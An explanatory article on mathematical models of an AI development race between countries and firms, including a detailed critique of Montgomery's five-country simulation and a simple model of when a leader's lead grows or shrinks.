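# Modelling the AI race as an investment game between countries, and when a few leaders come to dominate

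## What a model of an AI investment race contains

Several governments, with the United States and China in front, are investing to get ahead in artificial intelligence (AI), which they see as a source of economic and military power. Economists and security analysts have begun to describe this rivalry with small mathematical models, in which a handful of countries put money or effort into AI each period, earn something from it, and pull ahead, catch up or drop out. The models are mainly used to work out when a few countries end up far ahead and stay there. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024), for example, simulates five countries, while Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research institute RAND, follows one leader and one follower.

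### The parts

In a simple example with two invented countries, country A starts with a capability of 100 and country B with 80, where capability is a single number for how advanced a country's AI is. One rule turns capability into a return, which is what the country gains from its AI in one period before costs. Here the return equals capability, so A earns 100 and B earns 80. Each country then chooses how much to invest. If both put a tenth of their return back into AI, A invests 10 and B invests 8. A second rule turns investment into new capability. If each unit of investment raises capability by 1 percent, A grows by 10 percent to 110 and B by 8 percent to 86.4.

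Modellers commonly measure who is ahead by share or by gap. A country's share is its return divided by the combined returns of all countries still in the race, so A starts with 56 percent. The gap is the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, here 100 to 80, or 1.25. Modellers often take the logarithm of the gap so that equal percentage leads count equally. For example, 200 against 160 is the same lead as 100 against 80.

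After one period the gap has grown from 1.25 to 1.27, even though A and B invest the same share of their returns. The cause is feedback, which means that being ahead itself makes the lead grow or shrink. Here, better AI earns more, and the extra earnings pay for investment that improves the AI further. The example also has increasing returns, meaning that doubling the input more than doubles the output. A country with twice the capability adds four times as much new capability per period. Under diminishing returns, each extra unit of input adds less output than the one before, as when a second data centre has to share the engineers of the first.

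Most models also contain a catch-up rule, which represents anything that shrinks the capability gap, such as imitation, published research, trade, theft or cheaper late entry. If B copies enough from A at the end of each period to close a tenth of the gap, the gap develops quite differently than it would without copying.

| Period | Gap without copying | Gap with copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
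| 1 | 1.27 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 1.43 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 2.24 | 1.31 |
| 12 | 4.18 | 1.51 |

With copying, B gains on A for five periods and then falls behind again. Copying always closes a tenth of the difference, while A's growth rate rises with its capability, from 10 percent at the start to more than 60 percent in the eleventh period. The result therefore depends heavily on the horizon, the number of periods a simulation runs. The same model shows the follower catching up if the simulation stops at period 5 and the leader pulling away if it stops at period 12.

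The remaining part is the dominance threshold, the level, share or gap at which a country counts as dominant. If the threshold is a capability of 200, A crosses it in period 6 and B, helped by copying, crosses it in period 7, so both count as dominant. If the threshold is a 60 percent share, no country dominates until A reaches it in period 12. The outcome is an oligopoly when several countries do well at the expense of the rest, for example when three countries get nine tenths of all returns and twenty others share the remainder.

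Published models specify these components differently. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also has a leader and a follower, and knowledge leaks from one to the other at a rate that depends on the size of the gap. The leak narrows the lead, but the follower overtakes only if the leader advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research. The same condition applies to B, which could copy a tenth of the gap forever without overtaking.

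### Equilibrium or fixed rules

Countries A and B follow a fixed rule of investing a tenth, whether or not that amount serves them well. In a game, as economists use the word, each country picks whatever serves it best given what the others pick. The modeller looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no country gains by changing its own choice alone. The two methods can give different results when conditions change. If new export controls make copying harder, a country on a fixed rule still invests a tenth, whereas a country in a game might invest more or give up.

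In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) solve a game simple enough to work through by hand. In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The enmity *e*, also between 0 and 1, is how much a team minds a rival's success.

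Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = μ/(*en*), provided this is less than 1. If μ and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and five teams choose 1/5, so the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. Safety falls as rivals are added because of the teams' incentives, rather than because of a rule written into the model. A simulation with fixed rules cannot produce this kind of result, because its author has already decided how the players respond.

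Many papers with "game-theoretic" in the title describe simulations with fixed rules, including the paper on the five-country model. In that model, each country adjusts its investment by a random amount, within limits that depend mostly on its share, and the code never compares what different investments would earn. Sytsma's model also runs on fixed rules, though Sytsma does not call it a game.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) matches four predefined strategies against one another, including "always safe" and "safe at first, then copy the opponent". It uses the payoffs in an evolutionary game, a type of model in which strategies that earn more become more common. When a strategy reacts to its opponent, the payoff comes from 10,000 simulated races per pairing.

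That procedure is a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with random draws and counts how often each outcome occurs. In the five-country model, the draws represent luck during the race. Sytsma instead draws the model's settings at random, in 4,000 combinations, because nobody knows the right ones. If half of those runs end in dominance, then half of the combinations tried lead to dominance, but that doesn't mean dominance has a 50 percent chance of happening.

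### Where the models come from

The oldest ancestor is a pair of equations by Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began to put the causes of war into mathematics while he served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. He published a first version in 1919, but the work reached a wide audience only in 1960, after his death. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations as follows, with *x* and *y* for the arms of two countries:

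d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

In Richardson's model of an arms race, each country arms faster the more weapons its rival has (coefficients *k* and *l*) and more slowly the more it has itself (*a* and *b*), an effect he called fatigue. Grievance adds a constant rate of arming (*g* and *h*). If fatigue outweighs the reaction to the rival, so that *ab* is larger than *kl*, both countries' stocks level off. With *k* and *l* at 1, *a* and *b* at 2, and both grievances at 10, each side stops at 10. If *k* and *l* rise to 3, neither ever stops. Sytsma's report centres on a similar question, which is whether the gap between two economies, rather than their stocks of weapons, settles or keeps growing.

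Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think", which is an adequate definition of a fixed-rule model. Governments have sometimes followed fixed rules. Smith recalls that before the First World War, British policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

Smith also passes on two warnings that apply equally to AI models. The first is that a model can reproduce a familiar outcome for the wrong reason. Richardson took the exponential growth of military spending between 1908 and 1914 as support for his theory, but domestic arms industries could have produced the same growth without any reaction to a rival. The second, from the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator in 1999, is that Richardson's framework implicitly assumes constant or diminishing returns. Under increasing returns, the dominant side grows more dominant,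 and the weaker side has reason to switch to a different weapon.

Around 1980 economists began modelling patent races between firms and solving the models for equilibrium. Doraszelski (2003) calls the early models memoryless because what a firm had learned from past research was irrelevant to its current effort. However much research a firm had done, it was no closer to discovery than a newcomer. No firm could be ahead, so the models could not be used to study whether leads last. In 1983 Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues let experience count in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, which allowed them to study when a small head start is enough to drive a rival out.

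Formal models of an AI race begin with Armstrong and colleagues, whose paper circulated in 2013 and appeared in a journal in 2016. Most later models also ask how likely a disaster is when racers can cut corners. In *To regulate or not* (2019), participants either pay for safety or skip it and move faster, but their risk of a setback rises the more often they skip it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds directly on Armstrong and colleagues, and its short survey of related work identifies a bidding contest by Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri as a model that does not discuss safety. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose when to stop developing a dangerous technology, and find that when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both can keep going until disaster occurs. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), they let the firms choose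 their speed while safety research advances at a fixed pace. They suggest that both models may also fit the United States and China. Root (2026) models those two countries explicitly in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the simplest version, they sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the highest growth.

Most of these games hardly deal with who ends up ahead. Armstrong and colleagues assign capability at random and resolve the race in a single step, so nobody has time to invest and pull away. Researchers have mostly studied the long-run contest for position with fixed-rule simulations, which model much more crudely why a country invests as much as it does.

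### Do early leads erode or grow?

The dispute behind the investment models is whether an early lead would last, particularly in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. On one view, AGI would transform economies but still spread as earlier technologies did. Rivals would invest, imitate and shift resources to catch up, and the only real uncertainty is how long this would take. Sytsma's essay on the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, cites as evidence Britain's loss of its monopoly in machinery and the United States' loss of its dominance in semiconductors. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, working under American export controls, released a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Analysts at Chatham House, a London policy institute, argue from trends in 2025 and early 2026 that it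 will become harder for one or two actors to dominate the industry, partly because AI with both civilian and military uses may give smaller countries a larger share of the market.

The opposing view is that AI, unlike a power loom, can help make its own successor. Sytsma describes three feedback loops that might turn a head start into lasting dominance. Better AI may speed up AI research. Wide use may produce data that improves the models, which then find wider use. Income from AI may pay for computing hardware faster than a rival can build its own. The last two loops could operate even while knowledge spreads, so Sytsma does not regard the DeepSeek release as decisive. A country can match the best models and still trail in how widely it uses them and in the hardware it has to run them.

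Much of the disagreement is about how fast the technology spreads relative to the leader's progress. The online essay *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that a leading country could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. In an exchange about the essay, one side held that keeping the technology from spreading would take a large, coordinated effort. The other replied that leaks, spying and ordinary imitation happen at a human pace, and do not speed up a hundredfold because AI has made the leader's progress that much faster. Countries A and B show the same pattern on a small scale, with copying strong enough at first but too weak later.

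But the leader's growth may not keep accelerating. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, map how a nation's AI depends on chips, electricity, water and skilled workers, all of which take time to add. They expect growth to flatten into an S-shape as these run short. If the leader reaches these limits first, its followers have time to catch up. The history of Britain's machines and America's chips also suggests that leads erode. However, neither technology did research on its own replacements, so this history is weak evidence about AI that does, which is the feedback loop that most worries people who expect a lead to last.

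## A simulation of five countries, rule by rule

In September 2024 Richard Murdoch Montgomery, of the University of Aveiro in Portugal, posted *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race*, a preprint that simulates a ten-year race between the United States, China, Germany, India and Russia in monthly steps. Montgomery concluded that a few countries come to dominate, that an outsider sometimes joins them, and that countries which fall behind struggle to catch up. Several of these conclusions do not follow from the simulation's rules. Anyone can check this, because the preprint ends with the full program, a little over a hundred lines of Python.

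### One month in the model

Each country has a capability, *p*, and an investment level, *q*. Investment is an index of effort between 0 and 2, and no country pays for it out of what it earns. Two formulas turn these numbers into a return and a cost:

return = *p* × e^(1 − *q*) × 10,000, up to a maximum of one billion

cost = *p* × e^*q* × 10

Profit is the return minus the cost, and Montgomery gives no currency for these amounts. The value of e is about 2.718. If a country with a capability of 1 invests nothing, its return is 27,183 and its cost is 10. If it invests 1, the return is 10,000 and the cost is 27. If it invests 2, the maximum, the return is 3,679 and the cost is 74.

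A country dominates when its return reaches one billion. The program then freezes that country's numbers and excludes it from the total used to calculate shares, so the shares of the countries still racing add up to 100 percent.

In an ordinary month, a country's capability grows by the factor

1 + 0.1 × share + 0.05 × *q*

A country with a 20 percent share and an investment of 1 grows by 7 percent a month, with 2 percentage points coming from its share and 5 from its investment. The share term is the model's feedback, and it is weak, since ten extra percentage points of share add one percentage point to monthly growth.

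Each country's investment changes by a random step each month, and the range of the step depends on the country's share. Special rules replace the ordinary ones when any country comes within a tenth of the threshold.

| Situation | Change in investment | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Share below 10% | Up by 0.1 to 0.3 | Ordinary formula |
| Share from 10% to 30% | Up by 0 to 0.2 | Ordinary formula |
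| Share above 30% | Between 0.1 down and 0.1 up | Ordinary formula |
| Own return above 900 million | Set to 2 | 20% |
| Own return below 700 million while a rival is above 900 million | Set to 2 | 10% |

A country that loses more than 1,000 in a month has a 10 percent chance of leaving the race for good.

### The first month by hand

The race begins from these values:

| Country | Capability | Investment | Return | Share | Cost |
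|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.0 | 0.6 | 14,918 | 22.0% | 18 |
| China | 1.0 | 0.6 | 14,918 | 22.0% | 18 |
| Germany | 0.8 | 0.5 | 13,190 | 19.4% | 13 |
| India | 0.7 | 0.4 | 12,755 | 18.8% | 10 |
| Russia | 0.6 | 0.3 | 12,083 | 17.8% | 8 |

The United States has 67 percent more capability than Russia, but its return is only 23 percent higher. This is because Russia invests less, and in this model a country that invests less earns more from the same capability.

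Montgomery cites no data for the starting capabilities and investment levels, and later figures fit them badly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, against $12.4 billion in China, $4.1 billion in India and $3.9 billion in Germany. The Chinese figure excludes government funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Even so, it is hard to see why the two leaders should start level, or why Germany should start ahead of India. A Stanford ranking of national competitiveness in AI, covered in NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China*, puts India third and Germany further down.

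All five countries start with a share between 10 and 30 percent, so each raises its investment by a random amount between 0 and 0.2. If every country draws the average, 0.1, American investment rises to 0.7 and American capability grows by a factor of 1 + 0.022 + 0.035, or 1.057. The United States is then 5.7 percent more capable, but its return falls 4.4 percent, to 1.057 × e^0.3 × 10,000, or 14,268.

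The other countries fare worse. Germany's return falls by 5.0 percent, India's by 5.6 percent and Russia's by 6.1 percent, because their capability grows more slowly while the extra investment costs them the same proportion of their return.

With average draws, the United States and China reach the maximum investment in month 14. By then their capability has more than tripled, but they earn about 12,000 a month, less than at the start. Germany reaches the maximum in month 15, India in month 16 and Russia in month 17. After that, all five invest the same amount, and their growth differs only because of the small bonus for share of returns. A country with a quarter of all returns grows by 12.5 percent a month, and one with 15 percent grows by 11.5 percent.

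This lasts until the United States and China pass a 30 percent share, which happens in the fourth year with average draws. Above that share, the random step is as likely to go down as up, so a leader's investment can drift below the maximum while the other countries' investment stays there.

A country that invests the maximum needs a capability of about 272,000 to earn a billion. At 12 percent growth, the United States would need another hundred months after month 14 to reach that level.

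### The ten runs

Montgomery ran the program ten times, for 120 months each. The final returns, in millions, were:

| Run | United States | China | Germany | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 837 | 277 | 196 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 483 | 356 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 638 | 275 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 293 | 1,000 | 524 | 315 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 852 | 418 | 280 |
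| 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 370 | 235 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 337 | 342 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 992 | 483 | 283 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 416 | 182 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 322 | 331 |

The United States dominates in all ten runs, China in nine, Germany in seven, and India and Russia in none. The United States and China start with identical numbers and follow identical rules, so the difference of one run between them is luck, though Montgomery gives the United States "a slight edge". Germany comes close in all three of its failures, and in run 8 it ends less than 1 percent short. China's one failure, in run 4, is much stranger, because it starts as joint leader and finishes last of the five, behind Russia.

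The program also printed that −16 runs ended without domination, because it subtracted the number of dominating countries (10 + 9 + 7 = 26) from the number of runs (10). It should have counted the runs in which no country dominated and printed 0. Montgomery noticed the error and gave the correct figure in the text, but left the faulty line in the program.

### Montgomery's reading and what the rules allow

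Montgomery concludes from these runs that the model tends towards an oligopoly led by the United States and China, with Germany as a surprise contender. Capability can jump suddenly in the model, which Montgomery takes as support for the idea of a technological singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and progress accelerates uncontrollably. Montgomery adds that countries that cannot catch up may drop out altogether, and that the result could be a new "technological colonialism".

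Montgomery places all this within the next five years and describes how different the world of 2028 might be, but the runs last ten years. According to comments in the code, Montgomery had lengthened the race from 60 months to 120, and had also raised the multiplier in the return formula from 1,000 to 10,000, the growth of a country close to the threshold from 10 to 20 percent, and the growth of laggards from 5 to 10 percent. The five-year wording is probably left over from the earlier version. Even with the higher settings, no country could have reached the threshold in 60 months. Montgomery calls the new results "much more dynamic and realistic" but gives no evidence for the new values, so "realistic" seems to mean that the results look more like what one would expect.

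The output does at least show an oligopoly, with two countries dominating in four of the runs and three in the other six. But this does not fit well with Montgomery's own description of domination as capturing almost all of the market's returns, since three countries cannot each do that at once.

#### Investment that lowers returns

The most serious problem is that returns fall as investment rises in the return formula, whereas Montgomery writes that they grow, but by less and less. At a given capability, every extra 0.1 of investment cuts the return by almost a tenth, and going from no investment to the maximum divides it by 7.4.

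On a charitable reading, the formula describes a country that moves its engineers from selling current AI to building future AI, losing income now and gaining it later. The numbers fit this reading fairly well. A country with a steady 20 percent share that raises its investment by 1 immediately loses 63 percent of its return, but it then grows about five percentage points faster each month and makes up the loss after 21 or 22 months.

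However, the same formula offers an odd route to domination. A country that invests the maximum and earns more than about 135 million can reach a billion immediately by ceasing to invest. Every final return in the ten runs is above that level, including Russia's lowest, 182 million. India and Russia invest the maximum for most of the race, so both could very probably have dominated in every run by stopping their AI investment in the final month. They never do so because they follow fixed rules, but a player in an actual game would notice this option at once.

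The formula also interferes with the rule for countries close to the threshold. Montgomery introduces that rule as an acceleration, in which a country's capability grows by 20 percent in a month once its return passes 900 million. But the rule also sets investment to 2, which reduces the return of any country that was investing less. Suppose a leader's investment has fallen to 1.5 and it earns 950 million. The 20 percent growth would raise its return to 1,140 million, but the increase in investment cuts that to 691 million, leaving the country further from the threshold than it was at the start of the month.

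A laggard's return can fall in the same way. A country that earns 600 million with an investment of 1 drops to 243 million when a rival passes 900 million and the rule for laggards applies. This may have happened to China in run 4, but the preprint reports only final returns for the ten runs, so it can't be confirmed. A leader whose investment drifts down builds capability more slowly, but its return stays high, which hides the weakness until a special rule pushes investment back up.

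#### Countries that cannot drop out

No country can drop out in any of the ten runs. The exit rule requires a loss, which occurs only if a country's cost exceeds its return. The return is 1,000 × e^(1 − 2*q*) times the cost, so it is the larger of the two as long as *q* is below about 3.95. The program caps *q* at 2, where the return is still about fifty times the cost. The one-billion limit on returns doesn't change this, because a country that reaches it stops growing before its cost can exceed its return.

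The program uses profit only for the exit rule and the charts, so costs have no effect on who wins. Montgomery lists exponentially rising costs among the model's main features, but the race would run the same way if costs were zero.

The printed equations behave differently because they set no upper limit on investment. With average draws, investment would pass 3.95 between months 34 and 37, while returns were still in the tens of thousands. All five countries would then start making losses large enough to trigger the exit rule, and most would probably leave long before any came near a billion. Montgomery's warning about countries dropping out therefore fits the printed equations but not the program that produced the results.

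Where the text and the program disagree, it makes sense to go by the program, since it produced the results. *The code is the model* (Meisser, 2017) argues for this as a general principle in agent-based modelling, which simulates many separate actors that each follow their own rules. Meisser considers the source code to be the model, and the prose and equations to be only its documentation. The paper cites another published simulation with a similar mismatch, where a setting is 0.2 in the written algorithm but 0.02 in the program.

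#### Leaders that leave the total

The program also differs from the printed equations in a way that helps the countries behind the leaders. The equations always include every country in the total used to calculate shares, but the program leaves out countries that have dominated, so the remaining countries' shares jump when a leader crosses the threshold.

In Run 1, Germany finished with 837 million, India with 277 million and Russia with 196 million. Among these three, Germany has 64 percent of the returns. It would have 25 percent if the United States and China still counted. Excluding those two raises Germany's monthly growth at full investment from 12.5 to 16.4 percent, but Russia's only from 10.6 to 11.5 percent.

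There is no obvious economic reason for this accounting rule. When a country comes to dominate AI, its rivals would probably find customers, engineers and chips harder to get. In the program, they behave as if the dominant country had left the market and handed over its customers. Montgomery presents Germany's rise as evidence that unexpected contenders can emerge, but some of that rise comes from this rule.

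#### Catch-up that arrives too late

Two rules look as if they should produce the catch-up mentioned in the preprint's title. Under one of them, countries with a share below 10 percent raise their investment faster than the others. But no country starts below 10 percent, and with average draws Russia falls that low only towards the end of the third year, when it already invests the maximum.

The other is the special rule for laggards, which gives them 10 percent growth a month when a rival is close to domination. At full investment, the ordinary formula gives 10 percent plus a tenth of the country's share. A country with a 15 percent share would have grown by 11.5 percent, so the special rule slows it down. The rule also lasts only a month or two, because the program stops comparing other countries with the leader once the leader has dominated. Under the printed equations, the rule would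 stay on for the rest of the race.

The simulation is therefore little guide to real laggards, although Montgomery reports that laggards find it hard to catch up and concludes that early and sustained investment is critically important. The simulated laggards cannot imitate the leader, buy its technology or learn from its published research. They can only invest the maximum, as every country does within a year and a half, and wait for a leader to leave the total.

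#### Leaps that are ordinary growth

The rules also don't seem to produce the sudden leaps in capability. No random draw represents a breakthrough. Chance affects only investment, and the largest possible step, 0.3, changes monthly growth by 1.5 percentage points. Under the rules, capability cannot grow by more than 20 percent in a month.

Montgomery may simply have been seeing the shape of the curves. Anything that grows by 12 percent a month gains half its final height in the last six months or so. On a ten-year chart, the line looks flat for most of the decade and then shoots up, although its growth rate has barely changed. Returns can change more abruptly than capability, mainly because the special rules suddenly reset investment.

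### What the program is still good for

All of these faults are visible because Montgomery published the program, which few modellers do. Janssen, Pritchard and Lee (2020), in *On code sharing and model documentation of published individual and agent-based models*, checked 7,500 publications and found available code for 11.2 percent of them. The share was rising but had reached only 18 percent by 2018. It may be lower in transport research, where a survey of more than 11,000 simulation studies, described by Huang and Cetinkaya (2026) in *Advancing reproducibility and replicability in simulation*, found that about 5 percent came with any kind of repository. When a modeller keeps the code private, the model could contain the same mistakes as this one, and readers would have only the modeller's account of the results.

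Montgomery's program doesn't fix the seed, the starting value a computer uses to generate random numbers, so its draws change each time and nobody can reproduce the ten runs exactly. Huang and Cetinkaya describe a looser standard that suits such cases, which is to run the model many times and test whether the new results differ statistically from the published ones. With only ten published runs, that test would catch only large discrepancies.

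The program is also short enough to learn from, with about forty lines of rules. A reader with basic Python can follow a country through a month in a few minutes. Fixing a seed takes one line, and so does correcting the count of runs without domination. Keeping dominant countries in the total takes a little more work, because the program uses the same list to decide which countries to update. The program also crashes once all five countries have dominated, because it then tries to find the highest return in an empty list. This could happen if a reader makes growth faster or the race longer.

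The most useful change would be to make returns rise with investment, as Montgomery says they do, by replacing e^(1 − *q*) with an expression that increases with *q*. This is a single edit, but the modeller then has to decide how steeply returns should rise and whether the increase should taper off.

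## Choosing how returns depend on investment and on being ahead

To repair Montgomery's return formula, a modeller has to make three decisions. The first is how much capability an extra unit of investment adds. The second is how much more a country earns by being ahead: one that is 10 percent more capable than its rivals may earn 10 percent more than they do, or nearly all the returns. The third is whether the returns arrive every year or only when somebody wins. Montgomery's formula combines such decisions, which makes it hard to tell why a leader pulls away.

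### A minimal model of the gap

A model with three numbers keeps the causes apart. It is an illustration, not a published model, and it follows the logarithm of the gap between a leader and a follower:

next year's log gap = this year's log gap × (1 − *d* + *a* × *t*)

Here *a* is the percentage rise in capability that a country gets from investing 1 percent more, and *t* measures how strongly income depends on capability. If *t* is 1, a country with 10 percent more capability earns 10 percent more. It also invests 10 percent more, because every country reinvests the same fraction of its income. The fraction of the gap that catch-up closes each year is *d*.

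Suppose the leader is 10 percent ahead, with *a* at 0.5 and *t* at 1. It invests 10 percent more than the follower, which adds about 5 percentage points to its lead. If *d* is 0.3, catch-up reduces the lead by about 3 points, and the lead ends the year at 12 percent. If *d* is 0.6, catch-up reduces it by 6 points, and the lead shrinks overall. In general, a lead grows only if *a* × *t* exceeds *d*.

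| Year | Leader's capability relative to the follower's, *d* = 0.3 | The same, *d* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.27 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 38.6 | 1.01 |

The condition does not depend on the size of the starting lead, so a 1 percent lead grows or shrinks under the same circumstances as a 50 percent lead. In the model, the gap can first narrow and then widen, as it did between countries A and B, only if *a*, *t* or *d* changes during the race.

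The condition also holds for each pair among any number of countries, provided the three numbers are the same for all of them. Let *x* and *y* be the log capabilities of any two countries, and *L* the leader's. In one year the first country gains *g* + *atx* from its own investment, where *g* is growth that all countries share, and *d*(*L* − *x*) from catching up with the leader. The second gains *g* + *aty* and *d*(*L* − *y*). When we subtract the second country's new log capability from the first's, *g* and *L* cancel, so the new difference is the old one, *x* − *y*, multiplied by 1 − *d* + *at*.

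If leads grow at all, every gap widens at the same time, and an oligopoly is only a stage on the way to dominance by one country. Three countries with starting capabilities of 100, 90 and 80 at first receive 37, 33 and 30 percent of all returns. With *d* at 0.3, their shares after ten years are 56, 29 and 14 percent, which looks like an oligopoly, but after twenty years the leader has 98 percent. A lasting oligopoly needs another cause, such as the freeze at a billion in Montgomery's program.

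### What extra investment buys

When *a* is 0.5, doubling investment raises capability by only 41 percent. Despite these diminishing returns, the lead in the first column of the table grows because the leader keeps last year's gains and adds to them. Diminishing returns help a follower only if they bring *a* × *t* below *d*.

The value of *a* also depends on how fast the field is moving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR estimated, according to The Decoder, that each 1 percent gain in speed took about 16 hours of work. At that rate, a team that works 800 hours a year makes fifty such gains. A rival that works 10 percent more hours ends the year about 5 percent faster, so *a* is 0.5. If both teams work twice as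 much, the rival ends the year about 10 percent faster, and *a* is 1. METR considers the 16-hour estimate very uncertain, partly because most of the work went into ideas that failed.

Larger investments can fail too. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions that a cutting-edge model costs, and three of them have not had comparable success. Giving every country the same *a* therefore hides a good deal of variation, and a country's *a* may depend on management as much as on money.

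Research also tends to get harder as a field advances. OpenAI (2026), in a January report on AI as a scientific collaborator, gives the example of Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years. Keeping it going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the added difficulty slows all countries equally, it lowers *a* for all of them. But if the leader is working on harder problems than its followers, it slows the leader most, and a modeller could reasonably add the effect to *d*.

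### How strongly income follows capability

A government that pays for AI out of general taxation may invest the same amount whatever its AI earns, which makes *t* zero. If customers divide their spending in proportion to quality, *t* is 1. If they favour the best product more strongly than that, *t* is higher. When *t* is 2, a country with a 10 percent lead in quality earns 21 percent more.

This choice can decide the result. With *a* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.6, a 10 percent lead shrinks to 3 percent in ten years if *t* is 1, but if *t* is 2, the leader ends up almost 16 times as capable as the follower. A modeller who has no data on *t* can get either outcome by choosing a number that looks plausible.

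Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Todd expects this revenue to pay for more computing power and so for better models, which is the loop that *t* describes. However, Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's only three- to fourfold, although OpenAI still had the higher revenue. That fits a market in which customers switch quickly to whichever model suits them, where *t* could be high but another company could still take the lead.

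National figures would be harder to interpret because a country's investment combines private money, which probably follows expected revenue, with public money, which may not. A government might spend more because its country is behind, which would make *t* negative.

### One prize or income along the way

So far, income has arrived every year. Many race models instead have a single prize at the end, and *To regulate or not* includes both. In each round, its developers divide a fixed market income in proportion to their speed, and the fastest also wins a prize when it finishes. If one of five developers moves 1.5 times as fast as the other four, it gets 1.5/(1.5 + 4), or 27 percent, of the market income, and the others get 18 percent each.

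In the paper's examples with five developers, the market is worth 6 per round, the prize is 10,000, and working safely costs 1 per round. The fast developer skips safety and earns 1.64 per round, while each of the others earns 0.09 after paying for safety. These figures leave out the model's risk of a setback and the chance of getting caught. If the race takes 100 rounds at normal speed, the fast developer finishes in 67, and the prize makes up 99 percent of its total earnings. If the race takes a million rounds, the prize makes up less than 1 percent. The same formula can therefore describe a winner-takes-all race or an ordinary market, depending on how long the race is.

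A follower that earns running income stays in the race as long as its share of the market covers its costs. The four slower developers barely cover theirs, and would lose money if the market were worth 5 instead of 6. If the only payoff were a prize at the end, they would earn nothing before then, and should leave immediately if the fastest developer were certain to win.

If the winner is uncertain and each developer's chance of winning is proportional to its speed, a slower developer has about an 18 percent chance of winning 10,000. That chance is worth 1,818 on average, against costs of about 67 over the shorter race. A large prize can therefore keep distant followers in the race even when the income earned during it would not make continuing worthwhile, provided somebody finances them until the end. The prize also removes the feedback through income, since the leader has no extra earnings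 to reinvest until it has won.

A prize also makes hurrying more attractive. In *To regulate or not*, with five developers and a short race, developers that skip safety have the advantage unless the probability of a setback exceeds 94 percent. In a very long race with no inspections, developers that take precautions as long as everyone else does have the advantage once that probability exceeds about 17 percent. Part of the difference arises because a longer race gives developers time to respond to anyone who starts skipping safety.

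Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models an extreme case in which two players choose when to deploy AGI and the second mover gets almost nothing. In ordinary investment theory, a firm facing great uncertainty often does best to wait and learn more, but a player who waits in Tan's race risks getting almost nothing, so both deploy earlier than is good for them jointly. Tan finds that sharing enough of the prize with the loser would remove the incentive to deploy at an expected loss. This result depends heavily on the second mover's payoff being close to zero, which Tan infers from what a superintelligent system could do, not from any market so far. A model with only a final prize also leaves out the income earned before then, which Todd's revenue figures show is already substantial.

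### Whether AI progress now feeds itself

In the minimal model, better AI leads to more investment only because it earns more. AI that does AI research also adds to a country's lead directly, since a more capable country gets more research out of the same budget. If a 10 percent lead brings in 10 percent more income and also makes research 5 percent more productive, the leader's effective investment is about 15 percent higher, and *t* rises from 1 to 1.5. With *a* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.6, a 10 percent lead then grows to 47 percent in ten years, instead of shrinking to 3 percent.

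Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider what happens if AI takes over the research entirely. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but further improvements become harder to find. For example, AI software might become twice as good in a year, doubling the amount of research AI can do. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each takes 2.5 times as much work, the second takes fifteen months and progress slows down. Eth and Davidson conclude from past improvements in algorithms that this feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns.

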